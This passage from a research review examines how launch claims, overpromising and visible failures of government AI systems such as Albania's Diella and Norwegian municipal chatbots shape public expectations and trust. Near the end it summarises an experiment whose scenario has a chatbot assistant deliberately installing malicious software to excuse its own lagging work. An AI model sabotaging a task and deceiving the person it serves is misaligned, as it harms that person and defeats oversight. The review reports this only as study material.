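In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that people rely less on an AI tool after it fails at easy tasks than after it fails at hard ones. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool on further tasks, each worth 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants' stated expectations of AI did fall slightly more after the easy errors.

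The setting may explain the difference. These participants saw ten results and a summary with the error rate, so they had little need to guess the tool's ability from one example. Anthis and colleagues suggest that errors on easy diagrams formed as clear a pattern as errors on hard ones, and that people may accept an odd pattern if they can learn it. A newspaper reader who knows of one wrong answer about part-time work is much more like the participants in the mathematics experiment.

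### What people expect of AI in public services

Fischer and Döring (2024), in *The (next) savior has arrived?*, surveyed 1,577 people in Germany in 2020 and 413 in Austria in 2021. Respondents rated the effect they expected new technologies such as AI, big data and robotics to have on services, from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). They expected small gains in efficiency, quality and affordability, and little or no improvement in general satisfaction, well-being or data protection. Austrians, whose public services are more digital, were somewhat more optimistic than Germans on almost every measure. Expectations for public bodies and private companies were nearly the same, except that people expected companies to gain more in efficiency.

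The Austrians also said how much the technologies should affect each outcome. These normative answers were higher than the forecasts on every measure, with the widest gap for data security and a narrower one for efficiency. Fischer and Döring interpret the gap as doubt that government can deliver what people want, but they also allow that people may not know what government can already do. *Interpreting expectations* found in an experiment that asking both questions together made citizens' interpretations differ even more, so the low forecasts are more reliable than the exact size of the gap. All the answers date from before ChatGPT.

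About 100 Norwegian municipalities share a chatbot called Kommune-Kari, which handles about a million conversations a year. For *Chatbots as Part of Digital Government Service Provision*, Abbas, Følstad and Bjørkli interviewed 15 residents whom they had asked to try it at least twice in the preceding week. Most had found other organisations' chatbots unsatisfactory, which lowered their expectations of this one. Most said Kommune-Kari exceeded those expectations because it could help with general questions.

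The same residents expected little help with personal or complicated questions. One asked when the municipality would collect paper waste at a particular address and got a link to the collection calendar, although the chatbot could have given the day. Most also said they trusted the chatbot largely because they trusted the municipality, and one assumed its information was correct because it came from there. The municipality's reputation therefore set part of their expectations before the chatbot had answered anything. The interviews covered 15 people who had agreed to test the service, so they show how such expectations can form but not how common they are.

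How people use a government chatbot can be quite different from what they say about it. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, ran an online experiment with the charity Nesta in which just over 5,000 UK adults used government web pages to answer questions about a rent dispute and a constipated child. Some had only the ordinary page, and the rest also had one of four versions of a chatbot. Only 40% of those with a chatbot used it, though 50% did when it filled the top of the page. People with a chatbot answered slightly less accurately and took longer than people without one, even though BIT found no inaccurate information in the chatbot's answers.

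Their opinion of the technology still improved. Among people with a chatbot, 75% supported using AI to help citizens find information and solve problems, compared with 63% of those without. People with a chatbot also trusted AI more in general (63% against 56%), whether or not they had used the chatbot. BIT suggests that the tasks felt easier, or that a government website made the tool seem more reliable. If the second explanation is right, an agency raises expectations of a chatbot just by putting it on an official page, before making any claims about it. The experiment did not measure trust in government.

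### Commercial assistants as a yardstick

Many people now come to a government chatbot after using a commercial one. Computer Weekly's *From Whitehall to WhatsApp* cites a UK government survey in which 60% of people had used a chatbot in the past three months and 44% used one at least monthly. It also claims that citizens increasingly want government to match the speed and simplicity of the private sector. The consultancy Gartner makes a similar claim in IDM's *AI Chatbots Must Earn Citizen Trust*, which reports on the firm's 2025 surveys. Neither article describes a test of whether using commercial assistants changes what people expect from government ones, and no published study appears to have done one.

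Using commercial AI could plausibly raise people's expectations of government AI. *Compared to What?* (2017) found that comparisons with other organisations counted for almost twice as much in citizens' evaluations of performance as comparisons with the past. The Norwegian residents compared the chatbot Kommune-Kari with Google and the municipal website, and some thought it added nothing to either. But familiarity could also lower people's predictions of how well government AI will work, even as it raises their standards. Someone who uses an assistant every day has seen it make confident mistakes, so she may predict more errors from a government chatbot and still think it should be as quick and personal as the one on her phone.

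*Conversational AI is coming to government* (Gold, 2026), written by an executive at a government supplier, reports that Britain launched GOV.UK Chat in its official app in May 2026, after more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions since March. Britain could now test whether people's expectations of government AI are related to their use of commercial assistants by asking new users about both before their first question. However, heavy users of commercial assistants may differ from other people in other ways.

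### How much an agency controls

An agency most influences expectations of an unfamiliar system among people who read its announcement, believe it and have not yet tried the system. Even then, the Italian experiments suggest that one message may move the average expectation by only about a sixth to a quarter of a standard deviation. A blunt warning may move people more than a boast. Bad news had the larger effect in James's experiment, as did the description that undersold a commercial AI model in Morabito and colleagues' study.

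Design choices may matter as much as wording. Følstad, Larsen and Bjerkreim-Hanssen (2023), in *The human likeness of government chatbots*, warn that a humanlike chatbot may give people mistaken ideas of what it can do. Dreyfuss and Raux have some evidence for this. They had 117 people choose repeatedly between a human and an AI system on two sets of mathematics problems. The best strategy was to use the AI only for problems that people found hard. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Kommune-Kari has a woman's name and a cartoon face, which its owners could change more easily than the public's opinion of chatbots.

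An agency mostly cannot control normative expectations, at least in the short run, though it can avoid raising them with promises. It probably has the least influence over expectations of systems that score people for fraud, because the people scored often have no forecast of how the system will behave that an announcement could change.

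## What a broken promise costs beyond the poor result

A launch announcement that proves false may harm an agency even if it barely changed what the average person expected. A claimant who gets a wrong answer about part-time work can blame both the chatbot and the officials who said it could answer any question. To measure the harm done by the claim, researchers have to separate it from the harm done by the wrong answer, and they need to define which claims count as overpromising.

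### Which claims are overpromises

Officials overpromise when they claim more than the evidence supports at the time. How the system later performs does not change whether they overpromised.

Suppose an agency tests its chatbot on 200 typical questions and the chatbot answers 190 correctly. "About 95% accurate" is a fair summary. "At least 95% accurate" overstates the result, because with only 200 questions, the true accuracy could quite plausibly be as low as 91%. Even "about 95%" is an overstatement if officials chose easy questions for the test and claimants ask harder ones.

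Suppose an agency says its AI system is "about 95%" accurate, and an unforeseen change in the benefit rules then cuts accuracy to 85%. The agency's claim was an honest error, since the evidence supported it at the time. If officials see the new figure and keep saying 95%, they are overpromising from that day.

An ambitious promise can be well supported. If an agency's chatbot got 4,975 of 5,000 real questions right, the agency can reasonably promise 99% accuracy and will probably keep that promise. An agency that claims 95% without testing its chatbot has overpromised, even if the chatbot happens to reach 95%.

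An aspiration states what officials want, such as "we want the chatbot to handle every benefit by 2028". Officials do not need evidence that the system can already do this, but the statement implies that they have some reason to think the goal is within reach. If they have none, the aspiration is an overpromise too. A headline writer can also turn an aspiration into a promise by shortening "aims to" to "will".

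Newspaper readers see the claim and the outcome but rarely the test results, so they cannot tell an honest error from an overpromise unless an auditor or a leaked report reveals what officials knew. Experiments on this subject have a similar limit because they show people only a high promise and a bad result. They measure how much a broken promise damages trust, whether it was an honest error or an overpromise. A proven overpromise may do more damage because it is also evidence of dishonesty.

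### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced that an AI system named Diella would join the cabinet. According to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025), Rama said it would manage and award all government tenders to hire private companies. Dawn's *Albania names AI generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025) quotes his promise that tenders would be "100-percent corruption-free". At the time, Diella was a chatbot on the government's online portal that had helped to issue 36,600 documents and had provided nearly 1,000 services, according to official figures.

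Part of the announcement was closer to a plan than to a claim about performance. CADE's *Albania names first AI-generated minister to fight corruption* describes the handover of tender decisions as gradual. Rama could therefore say that a year without any AI tender decisions did not break a promise.

The figure of 100% is harder to defend. A record of issuing documents is not evidence about judging bids. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* pointed out that the government had not published details of how the procurement software would work. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had also given no details of the training data, code or human supervision. Officials may have had unpublished tests, but no realistic test could support a claim of 100%. Even if 300 trial tenders produced no corrupt award, the true rate of corrupt awards could plausibly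 be as high as 1%. An official can also write a tender's technical requirements to suit one company before any bid arrives, and an incorruptible judge of bids would then give that company the contract. By the definition above, the claim was an overpromise when Rama made it.

The government later described the system more modestly. A week after the announcement, it showed parliament a video of the avatar whose script presented Diella as a helper for people, not a replacement, according to Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. In February 2026 Diella was still technically a chatbot, according to Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, and an IT expert interviewed for that article knew of no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. In October Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported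 the economy minister as saying that public procurement would begin using AI that autumn. An undated page from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives the goal as autumn of the following year.

On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised purchasing. The headline of the public broadcaster's report, Kalemi (2026), *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, still says that "Minister Diella" presented it. But according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support each stage of procurement while humans make the decisions. Rama said that the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. He also promised that bidders will no longer have to collect paperwork, because Diella will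 draw on more than 40 public registers, and outsiders will be able to check whether he keeps that promise. Fourteen months after announcing that an AI system would award tenders, the government had dropped the idea.

The AI system had not visibly failed, because it had awarded no tenders. The visible failure was at the agency that developed it. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors had accused senior officials there of rigging tenders, though not the one for Diella, and had not yet indicted anyone. If Albanians' trust in their government fell during that year, the cause could have been the broken promise, the investigation or older scandals. Some people had expected nothing from the start. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) quotes a Facebook user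 who wrote that "even Diella will be corrupted in Albania". The case is therefore a clear example of overpromising but poor evidence of the harm it does.

### Two promises crossed with two outcomes

An experiment can separate these causes by randomly assigning people a modest or a high promise and then a good or a bad outcome, which makes four groups. The figures below are invented averages for trust in an agency on a 100-point scale.

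| Promise | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 60 | 48 |
| High | 63 | 43 |

As in the chatbot case, T is average trust. The costs of the failure and of the broken promise are the same differences as before, and the fourth group adds the gain from a kept promise:

cost of failure = T(modest, good) − T(modest, bad) = 60 − 48 = 12

cost of the broken promise = T(modest, bad) − T(high, bad) = 48 − 43 = 5

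gain from a kept promise = T(high, good) − T(modest, good) = 63 − 60 = 3

With these figures, overpromising does less harm than failure. Trust in the boastful agency is 43 after failure and would have been 63 after success. Of that 20-point gap, 12 points come from the failure itself, and a modest agency would have lost them too. Another 3 are the gain that a kept promise would have brought, and the remaining 5 are the harm done by the broken promise. A journalist who followed only the boastful agency might blame the boast for all 20 points.

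If p is the probability of a bad outcome, a high promise raises expected trust when 3(1 − p) is greater than 5p, or when p is below 3/8. This assumes that the promise does not affect p, but it would if the agency released its system too early in order to keep its word.

Statistical summaries can hide these effects. Averaged over both outcomes, the high promise in the table lowers trust by only 1 point, because the gain of 3 and the loss of 5 nearly cancel. The interaction, which measures how much more the outcome matters after a high promise than after a modest one, is 8 points, the sum of the gain and the loss. Readers can work out how much the broken promise reduced trust only if a study reports both figures or all four averages.

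### Street photographs and official statements

Van Ryzin (2013), in *An Experimental Test of the Expectancy‐Disconfirmation Theory of Citizen Satisfaction*, tested all four combinations of expectation and result for an ordinary service. The 964 participants read a statement by officials that set either high or low expectations of street cleanliness, then saw photographs of either clean or dirty streets. The photographs had a clear effect on satisfaction, but neither the statements nor their interaction with the photographs had a significant effect. Taken at face value, these results mean that breaking a promise of clean streets did not lower satisfaction any further than the dirty streets already had, and that keeping the promise did not add to satisfaction.

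Participants who said they expected more tended to be more satisfied, but the link disappeared when Van Ryzin used only the differences in expectation that the random statements had produced. This supports the suspicion that one general attitude shapes both answers. If so, high expectations probably did not cause the favourable effect attributed to them in the earlier surveys.

Van Ryzin's experiment was large enough to rule out a large drop in satisfaction from a broken promise, but not a small one. If the four groups were equal, each had 241 people. Comparing the two groups that saw dirty streets would then have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and would often miss a smaller one. The total effect of expectations in the pooled studies was only about 0.06 standard deviations, and an experiment would need roughly 8,700 people to have the same chance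 of detecting an effect that small.

Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu (2017), in *Reconsidering the expectancy disconfirmation model*, repeated Van Ryzin's experiment exactly, and then again with more extreme statements and performance. Both times, like Van Ryzin, they found an effect of performance but none of disconfirmation.

They then reversed the order, showing people the performance before the statements about expectations. This time the statements mattered, but the effect contradicted the expectancy-disconfirmation model. In *Revisiting the expectancy disconfirmation model*, an earlier conference version of the work, people who saw good performance were quite satisfied if they then read a high-expectation statement and much less satisfied if they then read a low-expectation one. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, meaning that people adjusted their memory of the performance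 towards the statement.

The order in which people hear about the promise and the result matters for government AI because many learn what an agency promised only when they read about the failure. If anchoring worked the same way in these cases, a newspaper's reminder of the agency's boast would make a failed chatbot seem better than it was. That seems unlikely when the article describes a plain error in detail. Anchoring is more plausible for vague results, such as whether an AI tool has "modernised" a tax office. A modest statement after a real success of that kind could make it look small.

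Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *A replication of "an experimental test of the expectancy-disconfirmation theory"*, repeated Van Ryzin's 2013 experiment in Hong Kong in 2017 and in Shenzhen in 2021. They found support for his findings and concluded that the model holds promise in a variety of settings. FORRT's *An Experimental Test of the Expectancy-Disconfirmation Theory of Citizen Satisfaction*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their replication as successful and the work by Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu as mixed. But Van Ryzin found that performance mattered and disconfirmation did not, so a successful replication is good evidence about performance and no evidence that people punish a gap between promise and result.

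### What a promise costs the person who made it

All these experiments measured how satisfied people were with a service. In *Expectation setting and retrospective voting*, Malhotra and Margalit (2014) also varied the promise and the outcome independently in a series of experiments, but they measured public support for the politician who had set the expectations.

The effect depended on the kind of authority the politician had. Malhotra and Margalit distinguish practical authority, which is direct influence over an outcome, from theoretical authority, where the politician has little influence but voters can still learn something about the politician's judgement from the forecast. With either kind, politicians who set high expectations lost support if the outcome fell short. Where politicians had neither, high expectations helped them whatever happened, which the researchers attribute to a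 liking for optimistic people.

A government has mostly practical authority over its chatbot, because officials decide which questions it covers, how long to test it, when to release it and what to say about it. If a private company supplies the underlying model, a minister cannot correct its errors but did choose the supplier and vouch for the product, so the case moves towards theoretical authority. Malhotra and Margalit's results predict a penalty for broken promises in both cases. In Albania, the president's decree made Prime Minister Rama directly responsible for Diella, which would make it hard to argue that he had no control over the results.

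A minister who predicts that AI will make the country richer within ten years has little influence over whether it does, and voters may not treat the forecast as a test of the minister's judgement. Such optimism might do the minister no harm, and could even be popular. Politicians therefore have some incentive to make grand claims about AI and leave agencies to make the specific ones, which people can check.

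Malhotra and Margalit found harm from overpromising that Van Ryzin did not, and the simplest explanation is that they asked about different things. A mayor's claim that a dirty street is clean may not change how residents rate the street, but it may make them think less of the mayor. If so, most research on expectations would miss the main harm of overpromising, because it measures satisfaction with services. This explanation is only an inference, and the studies also differ in other ways, including their topics and participants. Support for a politician also differs from trust in an institution. A claimant cannot replace her benefits office as voters can replace a prime minister, and she may blame the minister for overpromising while still trusting the staff.

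### Promising less on purpose

If broken promises reduce support, officials might do best to promise less than they expect to deliver. Lindstädt and Staton (2011), in *Managing expectations*, call this downward management of expectations. John F. Kennedy did it in the 1960 West Virginia primary, publicly forecasting less than 50% of the vote when a private poll showed him winning about 60%. Lindstädt and Staton built a mathematical model to explain why not everyone does this.

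Applied to government, the model's sender is an agency that knows whether its service is good or poor, and its receiver is a citizen who does not. The agency announces high or low quality. The citizen then decides whether to give up a small share of her resources, δ, to see a first performance, and then whether to give the agency her full support, which is worth w to it. A good agency performs well with probability τ, and a poor one always performs badly. An agency that beats a low announcement gains a reputational bonus, b, and one that falls short of a high announcement suffers a reputational penalty, c.

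Suppose the citizen will try the service whatever the agency says, and will support it on the same terms. A good agency that announces high quality risks the penalty c with probability 1 − τ. If it announces low quality, it earns the bonus b with probability τ. The advantage of understating is:

τb + (1 − τ)c

This can never be negative. With invented values of τ = 0.9, b = 0.2 and c = 0.5, it is 0.23.

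Now suppose citizens ignore any agency that announces low quality. Understating then earns nothing. If citizens give full support only after a good performance, a good agency that announces high quality expects:

τw + (1 − τ)(δw − c)

With w = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.86, so the agency takes the risk. A poor agency that made the same announcement would get δw for the first performance and then incur the penalty. Its total would be 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so it stays modest. High announcements are informative because only good agencies make them.

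This holds only if c, the penalty for missing a promise, is larger than δw, the reward for being given a chance. If c were 0.05, a poor agency would gain 0.05 by boasting. In the full model, poor performers overpromise when observers already think that most performers are good, and good performers then have to boast too or lose their audience.

Lindstädt and Staton assume in their model that people react to the gap between promise and performance, and they cite surveys that include Van Ryzin's from 2004 and 2006. But the later street experiments suggest that, for satisfaction, the public hardly punishes the gap. If so, c, the penalty for falling short, is close to zero. Nothing in the model then deters a poor agency from boasting, and citizens would be right to disregard launch announcements.

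The argument for boasting also depends on the type of system. Claimants can ignore a chatbot that its own agency describes as limited, so the agency may need to promote it somewhat to get them to try it. An agency with a fraud-scoring system does not need to attract the people it scores, so by this logic it should understate what the system can do, or at least not boast. If it boasts anyway, it may be addressing the finance ministry that pays for the system, but the people it scores will hear the same claim.

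Understating also protects an agency only if people remember the modest claim when they judge the result. In *On Averting Negative Emotion* (Cho and Cho, 2018), 139 business students chose a target return of between 0 and 20% for an imaginary share portfolio. A computer then told each student that the portfolio had beaten the target. Among students who saw only their return, setting a low target did not protect against disappointment. Those with low targets rated their disappointment at 5.42 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.14 for those with high targets.

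Students with low targets also received lower returns, and disappointment at earning less may explain part of the difference. When the computer repeated the student's own target alongside the result, disappointment in the low-target group fell to 3.04, compared with 2.18 in the high-target group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cho and Cho conclude that, without a reminder, people compare a result with the best they can imagine. If so, the candid agency's statement at launch that one answer in ten would be wrong would do little good a year later unless officials repeated it when an error reached the newspapers. However, the students had chosen their own targets, and people may give less weight to a low target that an agency has set for them.

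### AI systems that beat or miss their billing

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people talk to what they believed was an AI agent. Human operators secretly controlled it, so it performed at a human level in every condition. The description varied, comparing the agent to something more or less competent, as a designer might compare a chatbot to a toddler or an experienced butler. After using the agent, participants evaluated it more favorably when the description had suggested less competence.

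In Khadpe and colleagues' study, which falls in the good-outcome column of the two-by-two design, a modest promise did better than an ambitious one that was kept. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment with commercial models, by contrast, people who had read an inflated description still thought slightly better of the model after using it. Khadpe and colleagues' agent was at least as able as a person, so it could easily be a pleasant surprise to people who had read a modest description, while the commercial models had visible limits. The two studies also described their systems differently, one with comparisons and the other with what looked like product information.

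Khadpe and colleagues also found that people were more willing to try an agent described as more competent. Lindstädt and Staton's model has the same problem, where a modest claim produces happier users but fewer of them. An agency that wants claimants to use its chatbot instead of the telephone faces that trade-off, but one that mainly wants to avoid wrong answers might welcome fewer, more cautious users.

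*Understanding the Effect of Expectation Disconfirmation on Trusting Intention in Human-AI Teams*, a 2025 conference paper, suggests that exceeding expectations may not build trust in an AI system. It measured trusting intention, a person's willingness to depend on a teammate, when the teammate did better or worse than expected. When the teammate was human, exceeding expectations raised trusting intention and falling short lowered it. When the teammate was an AI system, both lowered it.

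One possible reason is that people want machines to be predictable, and a system that does far better than its description is as hard to predict as one that does worse. If the result holds for public services, an agency would gain no trust by understating its chatbot's ability and would do best to describe it accurately. But an AI colleague on a shared task is very different from a benefits chatbot, and trusting a teammate is different from trusting a public body.

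None of these experiments used a government AI system. Wuttke and colleagues tested descriptions of government AI but did not show people a result. A fuller test would give people a modest or a high claim about a benefits chatbot, then a right or a wrong answer, and ask separately about satisfaction with the answer, trust in the chatbot and trust in the agency. It would need about 1,600 people in each of the four groups to detect a broken-promise effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Two more groups could read the high claim and get the wrong answer. One would then learn that the agency's own tests before launch had supported the claim, and the other that they had contradicted it. The difference in trust between those two groups would be the loss caused by overpromising rather than by honest error.

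## How a visible AI failure affects trust in other systems and agencies

A failed chatbot can harm the agency that ran it and the politician who promoted it. It may also harm agencies that did nothing wrong. Suppose a claimant in a third region reads about the wrong answer on part-time work. Her benefits office has a chatbot from a different supplier, with no reported problems. She may still stop using it, or trust the office less for having it.

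How much she should change her mind depends on how similar she thinks the two chatbots are. Write s for that similarity, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same system). The rule for adaptive expectations can describe her forecast, with s in place of k, the speed of learning:

new forecast = old forecast + s × (error rate in the news − old forecast)

Suppose she had expected chatbots to be wrong 10% of the time, and the newspaper reports that the other region's chatbot is wrong 40% of the time. If s is 0.8, her forecast for her own chatbot rises to 34%. Had the story been about a clerk who was wrong 40% of the time, she might have thought that clerks vary a lot. With s at 0.2, her forecast for her own clerk would rise only from 10% to 16%. The same news would then raise her forecast four times as much for the chatbot as for the clerk.

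### Why one algorithm's error counts against others

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Transference* that people think algorithms are more alike than humans are. Psychologists have found the same habit in how people view nationalities and professions, where they see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own.

When 300 online participants rated how far various government algorithms and government employees belonged to the same group as they did, the algorithms averaged 1.86 on a seven-point scale and the employees 5.34. The researchers then tested whether seeing algorithms as a separate group makes one algorithm's failure lower trust in others. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants and preregistered all of them, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

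In the first study, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, which was true, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm used by the state of Kentucky, or a person working for it, was to miscalculate disability benefits, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

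The gap was again about half a point when a nationally representative American sample read about wrong benefit payments in Britain, and when people with a background in technology read about false fraud accusations in Michigan. Half a point is a modest effect, about a third of a standard deviation. In every study, people who had read about a human failure also rated another failure as more likely than not. Reading about a human failure may therefore also make people expect another, or people may expect benefit offices to make mistakes anyway.

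A study of 502 people tested whether people see algorithms as more alike than human workers, and so expect one algorithm's failure to be repeated elsewhere. All participants first read that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are wrong, so both groups started from the same figure. One group then read about an algorithm's failure in Michigan, and the other about a person's. The average rating of the risk of a failure in Arkansas was 5.44 for an algorithm and 4.77 for a person. Participants also rated how similar the algorithms or people doing this work across the country were to one another, averaging 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in risk ratings. The remainder was not statistically significant.

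However, participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so those who had just said that another algorithm would fail had a reason to call algorithms alike. Participants also took a 16-question test on AI, and those who scored well showed the same gap as those who scored badly. Teaching the public how AI works may therefore do little to stop one failure from damaging confidence in other systems.

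### Two statements that removed the gap

Better evidence for the explanation comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some of the 403 participants read that different states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. Participants who did not read this put the risk of another failure at 5.28 for an algorithm and 4.39 for a person. Those who did put it at 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is also evidence against the idea that people simply dislike algorithms, because reading about contractors would not make them like algorithms more.

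Human oversight had a similar effect. In one study, 304 people read about a failure in Michigan's disability benefits and then judged a planned system in Ohio. They rated the risk of wrong calculations at 5.39 if an algorithm would decide alone, and at 4.60 if a person had failed in Michigan and a person would decide in Ohio. If an algorithm had failed in Michigan but Ohio's algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, the rating was 4.30, not statistically different from the rating for a person alone.

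In both experiments the statement was about the second system, so an agency whose system has not failed can use it. The claimant's own benefits office could tell her that its chatbot comes from another supplier or that staff check its answers, provided this was true. Longoni and colleagues think government systems are unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies develop their own or hire different contractors. This is more true of benefit calculators than of recent chatbots, many of which run on large language models from a handful of companies. The boastful and the candid agency bought the same chatbot, so a claimant in either region would be right to treat an error in the other region as evidence about her own agency's chatbot.

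An agency that advertises human oversight is also overpromising if its officials approve whatever the algorithm proposes, and a later failure would reveal this.

The gap was also smaller among people at ease with technology. In a study of 400 people, it was statistically significant only among those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort with new technology. The average score was 3.41, close enough to the threshold that many people were below it.

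One objection is that the human version of each story was the algorithm version with a few words changed, which made some stories odd. In one, a single poorly trained person pushed benefit claimants across Britain into hunger and debt. Participants may have been comparing a bad system with a bad worker, and one bad employee is weak evidence about employees elsewhere, whereas an algorithm may handle every case in a state. A further study of 299 people partly answers this objection because it added a brand, which is a fairer match for a statewide algorithm than one employee is. The predicted risk of another failure was 5.14 for an algorithm, 4.46 for a person and 4.21 for a brand, so the gap between algorithm and brand was no smaller than the gap between algorithm and person.

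### Applying for benefits and trusting the police

Most of these studies measured predictions of error, not satisfaction or trust. Four went beyond such predictions, and in three of those, participants read about a failure elsewhere and then rated how willing they would be to apply for a public service in their own state. Willingness to apply matters because people usually cannot choose whether an algorithm or a person handles their claim, but they can decide not to claim.

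In the fourth study, 200 people read about a failure by an algorithm or a person that the police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, employed to monitor and prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust the police in Rhode Island if that department employed an algorithm or a person.

The table shows averages on seven-point scales, where higher means more willingness or trust. Longoni and colleagues scored willingness in the opposite direction, so the table reverses those figures. The last column gives the part of each gap that their mediation analysis linked to predictions of error.

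| Outcome | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure | Gap | Part linked to predicted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to apply for disability benefits | 4.85 | 5.37 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Willingness to apply for family welfare payments | 4.03 | 5.07 | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| Willingness to submit a consumer complaint | 3.64 | 4.44 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Trust in a second police department | 2.52 | 4.02 | 1.50 | 0.36 |

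The gap in trust is the largest of the four, and it is tempting to read 1.5 points as the price of an AI failure. The study does not support that reading. Nobody in it read about a department where nothing had gone wrong, and the question was about trust in the Rhode Island police if they used an algorithm. The gap is therefore the sum of two differences:

gap = [T(person, no failure) − T(algorithm, no failure)] + [cost of the algorithm's failure − cost of the person's failure]

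As with the two agencies, T is average trust, here in the second department, and the loss from a failure is the trust it removes. The first bracket is the trust a department would lose by giving this work to an algorithm even if no algorithm had ever failed.

The published averages, 2.52 after the algorithm's failure and 4.02 after the person's, can't show which failure reduced trust more, because that depends on how much people would have trusted the department without a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that trust would have been 3.0 with an algorithm and 4.5 with human staff. Each failure then lowered trust by 0.48 points, so the algorithm's failure did no extra harm. If trust would instead have been 4.5 in both cases, the algorithm's failure lowered it by 1.98 points, about four times as much as the person's.

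The last column of the table suggests that the first bracket is not small. Predictions of error account for only about a quarter of the gap in trust and 24% to 30% of the gaps in willingness to apply. These shares look smaller than they are because a single rating is a rough measure of what people predict, but much of the reluctance probably has another source. Most likely, many people do not want an algorithm to make decisions about child abuse or their own income, however well it works. Wuttke and colleagues found that trust in government fell when descriptions stressed that AI decisions were hard to challenge, even though no system in that experiment had failed. The experiment with the statement about contractors does not settle this, because it measured predicted errors and not trust.

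The study also did not measure trust in the Allegheny County police, where the failure occurred, or in a department that uses no algorithm. Its result is therefore compatible with people distrusting police algorithms without thinking any worse of the police.

In the main studies, all participants saw a bad outcome, and no agency had made a claim that they could hold against it. The studies therefore cannot show whether overpromising would make a failure reduce trust more widely. It might, if people concluded that officials exaggerate about AI in general, but that would be an inference about officials, not algorithms.

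### Experiments since 2023

Longoni and colleagues ran their studies before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when few participants would have had long conversations with an AI system. People who now use several assistants might have learned that these systems differ. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments suggesting that the effect persists. In a range of settings, people drew broader conclusions from an AI system's error than from a comparable human error.

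They, however, attribute the effect to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. If they are right, an agency would benefit from showing that it had found the cause of an error and corrected the system. If the effect instead arises because people see AI systems as similar, showing the correction would reassure them about that system but do little for trust in the others. Both beliefs could contribute, since someone who thinks all algorithms are rigid already thinks they are alike in one respect.

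Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, studied unrelated algorithms. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises this line of work as finding that one system's poor performance on tasks such as forecasting made people less willing to use the others. It also cautions that research on such spillovers has mostly used separate systems or hypothetical scenarios. Participants typically read a paragraph about a failure they had never heard of. By contrast, named officials and a history were part of the news about Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and New York City's MyCity chatbot, which gave businesses wrong legal advice.

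*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments in which, unlike in the police study, some participants read about an assistant that did nothing wrong. In the first, 720 Americans read about a chatbot or human office assistant. The assistant either downloaded ordinary software or deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants, or human personal assistants, were in general to behave immorally.

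One assistant's sabotage raised the rating of chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale, and the rating of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. These increases did not differ statistically significantly, which Manoli and colleagues acknowledge is in tension with the earlier work on government algorithms.

In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and all 684 participants rated how likely AI systems in general and humans in general were to behave badly. Reading about sabotage by an AI raised the rating of AI systems from 2.51 to 3.61. Reading about sabotage by a human barely changed the rating of humans, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but people already had a low opinion of human morals. Even after reading about the sabotage, they thought AI systems were less likely than humans to behave badly.

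The first experiment may be the better guide for government. A claimant who reads about an incompetent benefits clerk may well think less of other benefits clerks, though she is unlikely to think less of people in general. An agency weighing a chatbot against its telephone staff should therefore expect a failure by either to lower opinions of others of the same kind, perhaps somewhat more for the chatbot. However, deliberate sabotage is very different from a wrong answer, and participants rated moral character, not trust in any organisation.

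### Leniency and error tolerance

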